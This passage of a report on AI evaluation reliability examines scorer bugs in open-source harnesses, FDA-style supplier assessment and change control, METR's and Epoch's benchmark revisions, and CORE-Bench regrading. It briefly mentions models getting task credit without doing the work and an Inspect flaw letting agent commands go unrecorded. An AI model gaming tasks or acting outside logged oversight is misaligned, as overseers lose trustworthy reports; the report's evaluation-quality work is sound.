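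Berriche and colleagues ran a differential test of two released programs on a task where models rate a vulnerability's severity with a standard code. One program looked for the code only on the last line of the reply, and the other took the last code anywhere in it. They disagreed on 30.4% of the 7,142 cases in which at least one found a code. The disagreement rate was 0.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 96.5% for Primus-Merged, which tended to keep writing after its answer.

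The next table shows which faults in this section each of the three methods could have caught. A busy team might have missed some of them, because it is easy to name the right test once the fault is known.

| Fault | Scripted sheet | Metamorphic test | Differential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rule takes intermediate numbers (Verma) | Yes | Yes, by adding arithmetic before the answer | Yes |
| Filter moves accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566 (Singh) | Yes, if it includes the form that the filter rejects | Yes, by rewriting answers in equivalent forms | Yes, with a looser filter |
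| Exact match rejects a letter followed by text (Berriche and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by adding a sentence | Yes |
| Unreadable replies dropped (Berriche and colleagues) | Only if it also tests the average | Yes, by blanking wrong replies | Only if the second program counts them |
| Error messages scored as replies (Berriche and colleagues) | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely, if both search for letters |
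| Last option mentioned wins (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | Yes | Yes, by adding an explanation | Yes, if the second program reads the requested line |
| Greek numbers misread (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | Only if the author knows the convention | Only if the tester knows the convention | No, if both assume English numbers |
| "I" read as an answer (Gringras) | Yes | Yes, by adding an opening phrase | Yes |

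Differential testing requires the least foresight because nobody has to imagine the fault beforehand, and teams often already have a second scorer, as Gringras did. Running the main study's extractor on the replies from the agent frameworks would have exposed the misread "I" at once. The method fails when both programs share an assumption, as with the Greek numbers, or when both score the same bad file, as with the error messages. To catch those cases, teams have to use the sheet and look at the raw replies.

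A second scorer is of little use if nobody acts when the scores disagree. The RedSage-Bench program effectively runs a differential test every time, because it prints three scores for the same replies. For Primus-Merged, two of those scores were 79.7 points apart. A team that uses such a program should set a limit on the gap between scores before the run, perhaps two points. If the gap exceeds that limit, the team should not report a score until someone has read the disputed replies.

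## Relying on open-source harnesses

A team can check its own answer extractor with a sheet of made-up replies, but most of the code behind its score usually comes from an open-source harness that other people wrote. Makers of regulated products also depend on other people's software, and they assess the supplier before relying on it. An open-source harness may have no supplier to assess, so its users need other grounds for trusting it.

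### How Zhao and colleagues collected the problem reports

To choose their 57 harnesses, Zhao and colleagues took 45 programs from a community list of machine-learning tools, then searched GitHub for 25 phrases used to describe harnesses, such as "evaluation library". A project qualified if it had at least 500 stars, which users give to mark interest, and some activity in the past year. The final set includes the EleutherAI harness, HELM and Inspect, a harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

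The researchers collected all 19,638 issues, open or closed, that users had filed up to 6 January 2026, and analyzed 16,560 of them. Two researchers labeled a random sample of 377 by hand. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa was 0.894 for where in the workflow an issue belonged and 0.758 for its cause, which was lower because one problem can have several causes. After settling their differences, they adjusted the instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, until its labels closely matched theirs (0.931 for the workflow and 0.873 for the cause), then used it to label the rest.

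These agreement figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have measured them on the same sample they used to refine the instructions. Even on that sample, the model's label for the cause differed from the human one about one time in ten. That matters most for small categories. The 8.3% share for code that runs but gives wrong results, roughly 1,370 issues, could easily be a point or two higher or lower. Such errors are probably still much more common at the scoring stage (25.9%).

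The counts do not measure severity. A typo in the instructions and a scorer that misjudges thousands of answers each count as one issue. The 500-star threshold also excludes the private harnesses AI companies write for themselves. Within the sample, the busiest projects contribute the most issues. The paper's text and figures give different breakdowns of causes by harness type, so those percentages are not usable.

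Only 22.8% of harnesses can quantify a score's uncertainty, and only 8.8% can raise an alert when a score drops. Zhao and colleagues point out that a whole class of defects therefore never reaches the issue tracker, since nothing prompts users to report them.

### Faults that produced plausible scores

One of the paper's examples is mean_iou, a function in Hugging Face's Evaluate library. The function was meant to calculate intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well a model outlines an object in an image. IoU is the number of pixels the model marked correctly, divided by the number that either the model or the reference marked. The function left the wrongly marked pixels out of the divisor, so it calculated recall, the share of the object that the model found.

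Suppose 20 of an image's 100 pixels show a road, and the model marks 60 pixels as road, including all 20 real ones. The correct IoU is 20/60, or 0.33, but the faulty function returns 20/20, or 1.0, and raises no error. A user found the fault by checking the function against another implementation.

The EleutherAI harness had a similar problem with ROUGE-L, which compares a summary with a reference by finding the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The harness gave Llama 3.1 8B a score near 1.0 on every summarization task in LongBench, a test built on long documents. A score that high would require reproducing the reference summaries almost word for word. The bug became known only when a user compared the harness's scores with those in published papers.

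Another fault in the same harness affected BBQ, a test of social bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* describes multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, each asked first with a story too vague to settle it and then with the missing details. After the vague story, the right choice is the one that means "unknown". The harness identified the "unknown" answers by fixed positions in a list. When someone ran the task on a dataset that arranged the answers differently, the harness misclassified more than 8,000 of them. The code was internally consistent, but it relied on an assumption about the data that users could not see in the settings.

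In the TriviaQA case, the score depended on the backend, the software that loads and runs the model for the harness. Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 with vLLM and 0.070 with Hugging Face's backend because the two handled tokens and text generation in incompatible ways. Someone who had run only the Hugging Face backend would have concluded that the model knew almost no trivia.

A setting can also have no effect. COMET, which rates machine translations, lets users choose between two mathematical functions, softmax and sparsemax. Two of its model types accepted "sparsemax" but never passed it on, so they used softmax instead. The configuration file would record sparsemax even though the scores came from softmax, which would mislead an auditor who read only the file.

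Zhao and colleagues recommend that developers run metamorphic and differential tests before they release a new metric. Both methods would have been suited to finding the ROUGE-L and mean_iou faults. But users cannot make developers run these tests, and they have to decide whether to rely on a harness as it is.

### What the FDA asks of a software buyer

A device maker that buys software remains responsible for showing that it is fit for its intended use, but it can start from the work the vendor has already done. In its CSA guidance, the FDA suggests four kinds of evidence about the vendor:

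- an on-site audit, where one is feasible
- certifications, such as ISO certificates or an independent auditor's report on a service company's controls
- the vendor's practices and documents for development, quality assurance and cybersecurity, including a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a product
- data integrity controls, such as access restrictions, encryption, the ability to keep and copy records accurately, and an audit trail that records each user's changes with the time

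The agency accepts that a buyer may have limited access to a vendor's information and that an audit may be impractical or inappropriate. The buyer may then use "any alternative combination of information" in a risk-based analysis. The buyer should also document what it requires of suppliers, decide how closely to control each one, and keep evidence for its decision.

Evidence from a good supplier reduces a buyer's work on low-risk software functions but does not replace the buyer's own tests of high-risk ones. In the guidance's example of the business analytics program, the buyer evaluates the supplier once, looking at its development process, quality system, certificates and security documents. That evaluation and a correct installation are enough for the help menu. They are also enough for the low-risk reports, partly because the supplier has validated the reporting functions itself. For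 the high-risk database connections, the buyer adds a detailed scripted test.

### A project with no vendor to audit

The FDA's list suits a company that sells a product and has reasons to answer its customers' questions. An open-source harness may come from a non-profit, a few employees of different companies and a changing group of volunteers. Both the EleutherAI harness and Inspect use the MIT license, which allows anyone to use the code and disclaims all warranties. If a scorer is wrong, nobody has a contractual duty to fix it or to tell people who have already published scores. An auditor would have no premises to visit and, in most projects, no quality manual to read.

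Unlike most buyers of commercial software, open-source users can read the code, the history of every change, the discussion behind it and the faults other users have reported. An audit is meant to show whether a supplier works in a way that prevents and catches mistakes, and much of that is visible in a public project's records. The FDA's wording leaves room for this kind of evidence.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that harness developers publish a machine-readable specification stating which stages of an evaluation the harness covers, which versions of outside packages and datasets it depends on, and where problems have tended to occur. None of the 57 harnesses declares its missing features in this form, so for now each user has to gather the information.

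### Assessing two harnesses from public evidence

The EleutherAI harness and Inspect make a useful comparison because both are used for published scores and have detailed public records. *Ecosyste.ms*, an index of open-source packages, lists basic facts about each. Its *lm-eval* page, which covers the EleutherAI harness, includes a result dated 11 August 2025 from Scorecard, a set of automated checks from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), while its *inspect-ai* page has no Scorecard result. The other evidence comes from the projects' release notes.

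| Evidence | EleutherAI harness | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A non-profit research group | A UK government institute, with outside contributors |
| Independent rating | 5.8 out of 10 from Scorecard | None |
| Review of changes | Approval recorded for 22 of 30 changes | No figure |
| Automated tests | GitHub runs unit tests | Present, though one could not fail until October 2026 |
| Open issues, late summer 2025 | 628 | 75 |
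| Stars, late summer 2025 | 9,961 | 1,281 |
| Security policy file, 2025 | None | None |

The EleutherAI harness had over eight times as many open issues as Inspect, but it also had nearly eight times as many stars. Each project had about six open issues per hundred stars, so the raw issue counts reflect popularity more than quality.

The 5.8 is also mainly a measure of security. No Scorecard check tests whether the harness calculates a benchmark's score correctly, which is what a user of scores needs to know. The harness lost points for having no security policy, not fixing the exact versions of its build tools and not using a program that scans code for weaknesses. It got full marks for active maintenance and for having no known vulnerabilities. The code-review figure is the most relevant, since it implies that 8 of 30 changes went in without a recorded approval. Many regulated companies'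 procedures would require a second person to approve each of them.

#### The EleutherAI harness

*EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists fixes in version 0.4.12, published on 11 May, for several bugs that could affect scores. In GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, a search pattern had been removing bracketed text from the answer options, which can damage mathematical expressions. In RACE, a reading test, the prompt-building code kept the marker for a blank but dropped the body of the question. In MMLU-Pro, the answers to the solved examples were placed in the user's part of the conversation. A function for calculating the median returned an arbitrary item from the list. A combination of settings for reasoning models that had "failed silently" now produces an error.

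Testing the median function on a few unsorted numbers would probably have exposed that fault. The project has unit tests, but a buyer who only counted them or confirmed that they existed would not have learned that this function lacked an adequate one.

The notes also show who found the problems. The release lists 59 changes, and more than 20 people contributed for the first time. One newcomer, under the username Chessing234, submitted 13 of the changes, including the fixes for RACE and the median. This is good evidence that an open project can benefit from outsiders who read its code, but it also means that these errors remained until somebody looked. A device maker can ask a vendor how it trains and supervises its programmers, but a harness user may know only a contributor's username.

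The group that has to check all this work may be small. Two people signed EleutherAI's notes for version 0.4.7 as the harness team. According to those notes, the team raises a task's version number when the task's behavior changes, which helps users see when two scores came from different versions.

A harness feature may not work correctly. The harness can report a standard error, which measures sampling uncertainty, but EleutherAI acknowledged in the notes for version 0.4.2 that earlier versions had overestimated it for groups of tasks such as MMLU. A reader who trusted those estimates might have dismissed a real difference between two models as noise.

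#### Inspect

Inspect's record is even more detailed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) covers 24 versions between 16 September and 31 October alone, and most recent entries link to the change in the code. Several entries in that period concern scoring:

| Version | Fault that the developers fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.3.264 | Answer letters in bold type or mathematical notation counted as wrong |
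| 0.3.264 | With 26 or more options, a reference answer of 0 meant option Z |
| 0.3.270 | One scorer, f1, counted repeated words incorrectly |
| 0.3.273 | The wrong model could grade replies when several models ran on one task |
| 0.3.277 | Two scorers gave full marks if the reference answer was empty after clean-up |
| 0.3.277 | Simultaneous requests to Hugging Face models could all use the first request's model and settings |
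| 0.3.287 | A blank option shifted the letters of the others |

The fault with simultaneous requests is particularly worrying because the harness could have attributed one model's answers to another. A scorer test would not catch this, since the scorer would still mark real replies correctly.

The changelog also lists faults that affect data integrity, the last item in the FDA's list. Inspect logs each run, so users can read the replies behind a score. But until version 0.3.284, the logged inputs and outputs could change when an agent later edited a message, so the log might not match what the model had received or written. Version 0.3.286 fixed a flaw that could let an agent's commands go unrecorded in the transcript. Part 11 requires firms to be able to detect altered records, and a regulated laboratory would treat faults like these as seriously as a wrong calculation.

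Two entries show the limits of judging a project by its paperwork. In version 0.3.284, the developers changed a test so that it could fail. Until then, it would have passed whatever the code did, and a buyer using a checklist would have counted it as evidence. The entire entry for version 0.3.279 is "Internal improvements", which gives a user nothing to assess.

The UK AI Security Institute backs Inspect, though its creator, JJ Allaire, is now a founder of a separate organization, Meridian Labs. The institute quotes Allaire as saying he has accepted contributions from hundreds of users, and quotes the evaluation group METR as calling Inspect central to its work. Organizations that depend on their own test results have a strong reason to report faults. But the package was still labeled "Beta" in 2025, and a company should not treat the institute's name as certification.

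An assessment of either project would probably end in conditional approval. The developers are active, they publish their mistakes and users can inspect everything, but the records do not justify accepting any particular scorer or task without a further check. The records would also have been little help in predicting the faults that Zhao and colleagues describe. A supplier assessment of the EleutherAI harness would have shown that its tasks vary in quality, but not that its ROUGE-L scores were wrong.

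### Whether many users make a harness safer

The usual argument for a popular harness is that other people have already found its mistakes. EleutherAI reports on the Python Package Index page for its harness, *lm-eval*, that it has been used in hundreds of papers and internally at dozens of organizations, including NVIDIA and Cohere. The release notes partly support the argument, since outsiders found and fixed many errors. A script that one researcher wrote for one paper may contain just as many errors, with nobody else to notice them.

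The way these faults were found weakens that argument. Someone found the mean_iou and ROUGE-L faults by comparing the output with an independent calculation or a published result. The TriviaQA problem shows up only when someone compares two backends. In 2023, users similarly noticed a gap between LLaMA's leaderboard and published MMLU scores. In each case, simply running it and recording the score did nothing to make the program safer.

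The examples show that the number of people who compare results matters more than the number of users. They do not show that harnesses are usually wrong, because issue trackers contain the faults that reached release, and the developers' own tests may have caught many more before then.

Suppose one user in 500 compares a task's score with an independent source, and any such comparison would reveal the fault. The chance that at least one user finds it is about 86% with 1,000 users and about 10% with 50. Popular benchmarks on the most common settings may therefore be fairly well checked, while an obscure task, an unusual backend or a new reasoning mode in the same harness is not, even though all the scores appear under the same respected name.

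Even a popular function can fail on inputs that few people examine. Inspect had been public for more than two years when its developers corrected how it handled answer letters in bold type, which is not an unusual way for a model to write an answer.

The company in the earlier example decides on extra safeguards based on whether a model solves 50% of its 300 security tasks. Because the harness is widely used, the company can reasonably do only light testing of the code that loads files and calls models. But nobody outside the company has run its 300 tasks, so the harness's popularity is no evidence that the prompt template and custom scorer work correctly, either on their own or with the harness.

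For that decision, the company should keep a short supplier assessment and add three checks of its own. First, it should search the issue tracker and the notes for later releases for every harness function it uses, because the installed version may contain a fault that is already public. Second, it should run a well-known public benchmark through the same backend and settings and compare the result with a published score. Third, it should score a sample of its own stored replies with a second program, because Zhao and colleagues advise users to check against an independent reference whenever they depart from a benchmark's designed configuration. The nightly training score probably needs only the first check.

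If the company finds a fault, it should report it publicly. Some users skip their own checks because they assume others have done them, and the project's issue tracker is often the only supplier record the next user will have.

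## Changing the harness and keeping scores comparable

A team that finds a fault in its harness has to install the fix, and the fix may change scores that people already rely on. Staying on the old version keeps the scores comparable but leaves the faults in place. Regulated companies handle this problem through change control, which determines what they have to retest and record.

### What triggers a retest

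In its CSA guidance, the FDA describes the validated state as a state of control that lasts throughout the software's life cycle. Device makers must also scale their revalidation effort to risk, and they use risk to decide how often to repeat their checks.

Risk also determines how a maker reports a change to production software for devices with premarket approval, the FDA's route for the highest-risk products. If the change could foreseeably compromise safety, the maker submits a 30-day notice. Otherwise an annual report may be enough. The FDA's example is a system that manages a factory's workflow. Changes to its progress tracking generally go into the annual report, but changes to functions that control critical temperatures or pressures may need a 30-day notice.

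An AI company could treat its harness in the same way. If a new scorer's results will inform a decision about safeguards, the company should tell the people making that decision about the change before the scorer produces a result. It only needs to mention a new log format in the release notes.

Changes outside the harness's own code can also affect scores. The research organization Epoch AI reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found that its model's score on an agent benchmark differed by 23 percentage points depending on which programming interface connected the model to the harness. The table lists a suggested retest for each kind of change when the score matters.

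| Change | What it can affect | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Report layout or log format | Normally nothing in the score | Compare one run's totals before and after |
| Averaging or statistical code | The headline figure | Recalculate old results from stored marks |
| Scorer or answer extraction | The marks | Rescore stored replies and read every reply whose mark changed |
| Harness version, prompt template or default setting | The replies and the marks | Compare the prompts, then run the same items on both versions |
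| Interface or company that serves the model | The replies | Run the same items through both, and count failed and cut-off requests |
| Agent tools or token limits | How far the model gets with a task | Rerun whole tasks |
| Test items | What the score measures | Start a new version and rerun the models that matter |

The programmer who made a change knows best what it affects, but someone who relies on the score should decide whether the retest is enough. The two of them should agree on the retest before anyone sees the new scores, or they may be tempted to keep whichever version gives the result they prefer.

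Singh's study of compressed models includes a good example of a change record. The plan called for one solved example in each GSM8K prompt, and the configuration file had `fewshot: 1`, but in the code this setting was an on-off switch that inserted three fixed examples. Singh kept the three because an earlier validation run had used them, and corrected the plan in a dated amendment. The amendment includes the decision-maker's name, the reason and a statement that nobody had yet seen any accuracy results from the experiment. A record for a harness change also needs the old and new versions, the affected scores and the retest result.

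### A bridging test

In a bridging test, a team runs the same model on the same items with the old harness and the new one, then compares the marks item by item. Suppose 40 of 1,000 items change from wrong to correct and 15 change from correct to wrong. The score rises by 25 items, or 2.5 percentage points.

The uncertainty estimate uses each item's difference, which is +1, −1 or 0. The mean difference is 25/1,000 = 0.025. The mean squared difference is 55/1,000 = 0.055, so the variance is 0.055 − 0.025² = 0.0544. The standard error is √(0.0544/1,000) = 0.0074, or 0.74 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 1.1 to 3.9 points, which excludes zero.

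The pairing matters. If the old score was 70.0% and the new one 72.5%, someone who had only those two figures and treated them as independent samples would get an interval of −1.5 to 6.5 points for the difference, and could not tell whether the harness had changed the score.

A small test may miss a large shift, so finding no clear difference between two harnesses does not show that they are interchangeable. Singh argues that anyone who claims equivalence should declare a margin in advance and test whether the difference is smaller. In the standard version of this test, the 90% interval must lie entirely inside the margin. Here the interval runs from 1.3 to 3.7 points, so the harnesses fail with a margin of either two or three points.

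Singh's formula for the number of items needed is approximately

n = 6.18 × d / m²

where d is the share of items whose marks change and m is the margin. It gives the test an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the true average difference is zero. With d = 0.055 and a margin of 0.02, the test needs about 850 items. A one-point margin needs about 3,400. Any real difference between the harnesses raises the requirement.

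The calculation is simpler when only the scorer has changed. The team can score one stored file of replies with both scorers, and if 40 marks rise and 15 fall, the new scorer raises the score on those replies by exactly 2.5 points. If each scorer always gives the same reply the same mark, repeating the comparison would give the same 55 changes, so there is no sampling error to estimate. A model judge may not be that consistent. The team still needs an interval to predict the effect on new questions.

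When the model has to answer again, some marks may change by chance. Running the old harness twice shows how many. Chance changes tend to cancel out in the average, but they add to the number of flips, so a team should not attribute all 55 to the new harness.

A shift of this size could matter to the invented company that requires extra safeguards at a score of 50%, because a model that scored 48.5% on the old harness might score 51% on the new one. If the 55 replies show that the new harness corrects misread answers, the company should accept the higher score and keep its threshold. If the new harness gives the model better tools, the company has to decide whether its threshold was meant for a model with those tools.

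### An option that nobody set

Teams often pin a harness to one version so that nothing changes without their knowledge. Singh pinned version 0.4.12 of the EleutherAI harness and still got an unexpected setting. Turning on the chat template, which formats a prompt as a conversation, automatically turned on `fewshot_as_multiturn`. This option moved each solved example out of the user's message and into its own turn of the conversation.

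Singh then changed one part of the configuration at a time and measured the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores, using 200 GSM8K items and 400 MMLU items. The last column below gives the results of the bridging calculation for Singh's counts.

| Change | Score before and after | Items to correct / to wrong | Shift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: solved examples in separate turns | 57.5% → 51.5% | 18 / 30 | −6.0 (−12.7 to 0.7) |
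| GSM8K: chat template off | 57.5% → 47.5% | 22 / 42 | −10.0 (−17.7 to −2.3) |
| GSM8K: all the harness's defaults | 57.5% → 49.5% | 22 / 38 | −8.0 (−15.5 to −0.5) |
| MMLU: chat template off | 41.5% → 46.0% | 51 / 33 | +4.5 (0.0 to 9.0) |

Moving the solved examples changed the marks on 48 of 200 items, though the test is too small to show that the average fell. Turning off the chat template changed 32% of the GSM8K marks, and compressing the model changed 28.7% of marks on average. The template also moved scores on the two benchmarks in opposite directions, so no single correction would work for both. Larger models may be less sensitive.

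A team can guard against this by saving the exact text of several prompts and every setting used in the run, including those the harness set automatically. Comparing the new prompts with the old ones after any update or option change takes seconds and would have exposed the extra turns.

Default values can also corrupt scores. In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe a harness they built with one part in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part hid the other part's verdict, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Their unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output all missed the fault, and they found it only by searching the database.

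### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR, which evaluates how well AI models work on their own, changed both its tasks and its evaluation software in January 2026, as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The task suite grew from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scoring function had errors or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect.

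GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose 11%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell 35% and 57%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, progress looked faster. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days under the old version and every 131 days under the new one. Over a year, that is growth by a factor of about 4.6 under the old version and 6.9 under the new. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, but most of the change comes from measuring the same models again.

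METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. To isolate the effect of the software, it ran three models on both sets of tasks in both programs. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
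| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The two programs give nearly the same results on the new tasks, which supports METR's conclusion. On the old tasks, two further models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria, probably because of its scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of program therefore has a small effect on average, but five models are too few to rule out a larger effect on a model METR did not test.

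METR also points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This is weaker evidence, because the old intervals allowed for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of theirs. GPT-5's old interval, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes. One GPT-4 version still fell below its old interval, with a new estimate of 3.6 minutes against a lower limit of 4.0.

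METR keeps the two versions as separately labeled series in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with public data. The statistical code needed change control as well. A mistake in regularization, a technique that discourages extreme fits, had inflated the estimates, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page now lists 3 hours 23 minutes, so GPT-5 has had at least three published time horizons.

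### Epoch AI's upgrade of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source Python projects by running tests on the repaired code. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its evaluation, which upgraded the scaffold, the environments in which the code runs and the token limits together. It re-evaluated key models, and scores improved significantly, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The default graph now omits all earlier results so that readers don't mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

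The changelog does not give each change's separate effect. The scaffold is a likely cause, since Epoch AI found elsewhere that switching scaffolds on this benchmark changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Testing each change on one or two models would have shown which of the three mattered, but agent runs are expensive, and Epoch may need only the total effect to rank current models.

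Over the next month, Epoch released three smaller versions, noting for each that it did not expect existing scores to change. One corrected how reasoning tokens were counted for Google models, and Epoch explained that the changes in that version did not apply to any model it had already evaluated, which is a sensible one-sentence risk assessment. For the Inspect upgrade, the changelog records Epoch's expectation but no test. Given how Singh's harness behaved, it would have been worth rerunning one model on a few dozen tasks to check.

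Epoch also shows how to estimate the largest effect a change could have without many new runs. It leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its systems. At worst, this could move a score by 3.2 points, if a model solved all the other problems and none of these. Epoch expects a much smaller effect, because models in an earlier set of runs solved 11 of the 16 at least once. GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard would change only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

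### GPT-5's mislabeled setting

GPT-5 lets users choose how much it reasons before it answers. AIGazine's *GPT-5 Benchmark Error*, an undated news article about a social media post by Epoch, reports that a bug in Epoch's code ran GPT-5 at "medium" in tests labeled "high". After the correction, "high" scored slightly better, but the scores for both settings still rounded to 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

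The error did little harm only because the two settings perform almost equally on that index. Epoch AI found a similar fault in an outside service, where one provider never received the requested reasoning level and one of OpenAI's open models performed the same at all three levels. A harness could catch both faults by comparing how many tokens the model uses at each setting. If "high" uses no more than "medium", someone should check what the harness sent.

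Fixing such a bug also means finding every other result it could have affected. For an index, these may include the values of models that the bug never touched. Epoch AI fits its scale to all the data together, so a model's value can shift slightly when only other models' data have changed. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that GPT-5 at "medium" was one of the scale's two fixed points. If the bug had changed that model's runs instead, correcting it could have moved every value.

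### Old models and the cost of running them again

The safest way to compare old and new models after the harness changes is to run them all again, as Hugging Face did after correcting its MMLU scores. With agent tasks this becomes expensive. Running all 33 of METR's earlier models once on 228 tasks would take 7,524 attempts. METR re-estimated 14 of them, which takes 3,192 attempts at one per task. It left out models that had been withdrawn, needed major changes to the scaffold, or were too far behind the leaders of their time to affect the trend.

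The order of changes affects how many tasks must be rerun. Of METR's 228 tasks, 102 were unchanged and 13 had only a new estimate of how long humans take, which requires recalculation but no new run. If METR had changed only the tasks, it could have reused the old results for these 115 and run the other 113. Because it also changed the software, the old results for all 228 were in question. When only the scorer changes, evaluators can rescore stored replies, which saves even more runs.

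Some older models are no longer available to rerun. For its long-term trend, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but this is limited reassurance because the three earliest estimates were reused unchanged. METR could not have converted them with a fixed factor, because the estimates for the models it reran changed by anywhere from −57% to +55%.

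The best time to deal with this is before a model is withdrawn. METR ran two models on the new tasks in Vivaria, the old software, before the developers withdrew the models, and disclosed that those results came from Vivaria. Teams can also keep a few downloadable models as permanent references and run them on their own hardware with every version of the harness. If a model is gone and nobody kept its replies, its old score should stay in the old series, and any graph that shows both the old and new series should have a visible break between them.

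### Version labels and expiry dates

Gilda and Gilda argue that every score should have a scope (the task, language, kind of model and date) and a validity window, after which someone should repeat the evaluation. They suggest a window of weeks for a score from crowd workers, months for a controlled human study and no limit for a mathematical proof. An expired score would count as uncertain, not as disproved. They also want version numbers on result files, because their own format changed 13 times in five weeks and an analysis script can compare scores from incompatible versions without warning.

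They anticipate the objection that teams will rerun a benchmark merely to renew its date, and answer that a rerun does not turn weak evidence into strong evidence. That is true, but the choice of window is still arbitrary, and they offer no data on how fast scores go stale. An event is often a better trigger than a date. A score from a pinned harness can remain a correct record of that run for years, but a new scaffold can immediately make it useless for comparison. On 23 February 2026, eleven days after Epoch's upgrade, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing the benchmark because of contamination. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the new suite nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solve most of it, only weeks after its release. Teams could not have predicted either date by using a fixed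 window.

Version labels are easier to justify, and they have to identify more than the benchmark. Epoch AI publishes task definitions that closely match the code it runs, and plans to link each run to the exact revision of that code. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised published scores for its Astra model and explained that "things like harness, reasoning level and other factors inform evals." That explanation lists possible causes, but a usable change record would give each score's old and new values, the harness version and reasoning level used for each, and the reason for the revision.

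## CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, where working software gave misleading scores

A team can control every change to its harness and still publish a misleading score, because the harness may be correctly applying a bad grading rule or answer key. This happened with CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can rerun the code behind scientific papers. In late November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it. In early December, the benchmark's creators put the model's score at 95%.

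### How one score went from 42% to 95%

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) draws its tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, all with code on CodeOcean, a website that packages research code so that others can run it. At the hardest of three levels, an agent gets the code, the data and a README file. It must install the software, find the right command, run it, and answer questions about the output, such as a neural network's test accuracy after ten rounds of training. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right. The test set has 45 papers, and the best agent in 2024 solved the tasks for 21% of them.

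The 42% came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking hosted at Princeton University, which ran the model in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. He also investigated the results and told the HAL team about grading errors that made the score too low. The team spent three days checking, and Kapoor (2025) announced the corrected figure on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

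| Scaffold and grading | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The percentages come from HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, and the task counts are calculated from them. The team graded eight affected tasks as correct and removed one. Adding eight to 35 gives 43, not 42, so either one of the eight or the removed task had already passed. A change record listing each task's old and new marks would show which.

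### A grading rule that shrinks to a point

Some research code gives a slightly different result each time, so Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code by hand three times. They accepted an answer if it fell within a 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the next result. For three runs with mean m and sample standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ m ± 4.97s

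The 4.30 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only three runs. The 1/3 allows for error in the mean. If three runs give accuracies of 0.842, 0.845 and 0.851, the mean is 0.846, s is about 0.0046, and the scorer accepts any value from about 0.823 to 0.869.

But only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. When a question asks for a number and all three runs agree exactly, s is zero and the interval shrinks to the mean, so the rule is strictest for the papers that reproduce best. If every run prints 0.84615385, the scorer accepts only 0.84615385. An agent fails the whole task if it reports 0.846 or if its computer produces a slightly different last digit.

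Not all of the nine affected tasks were of this kind. Kapoor says the team regraded eight of them because the scorer penalized tiny numerical differences where results never varied, and because some questions allowed more than one valid reading. The shrinking interval therefore accounts for only part of the 18-point rise, and Kapoor doesn't say how many tasks each reason explains. The team removed the ninth task because its code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works.

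This scorer would have passed verification because it calculated the published interval correctly, but a simple validation test would have caught the problem. In that test, someone who had no part in making the answer key reproduces a few papers on a different computer and records the results as a person normally would, and the scorer should pass them. Siegel and colleagues used all three manual runs to build the key, leaving none to test it.

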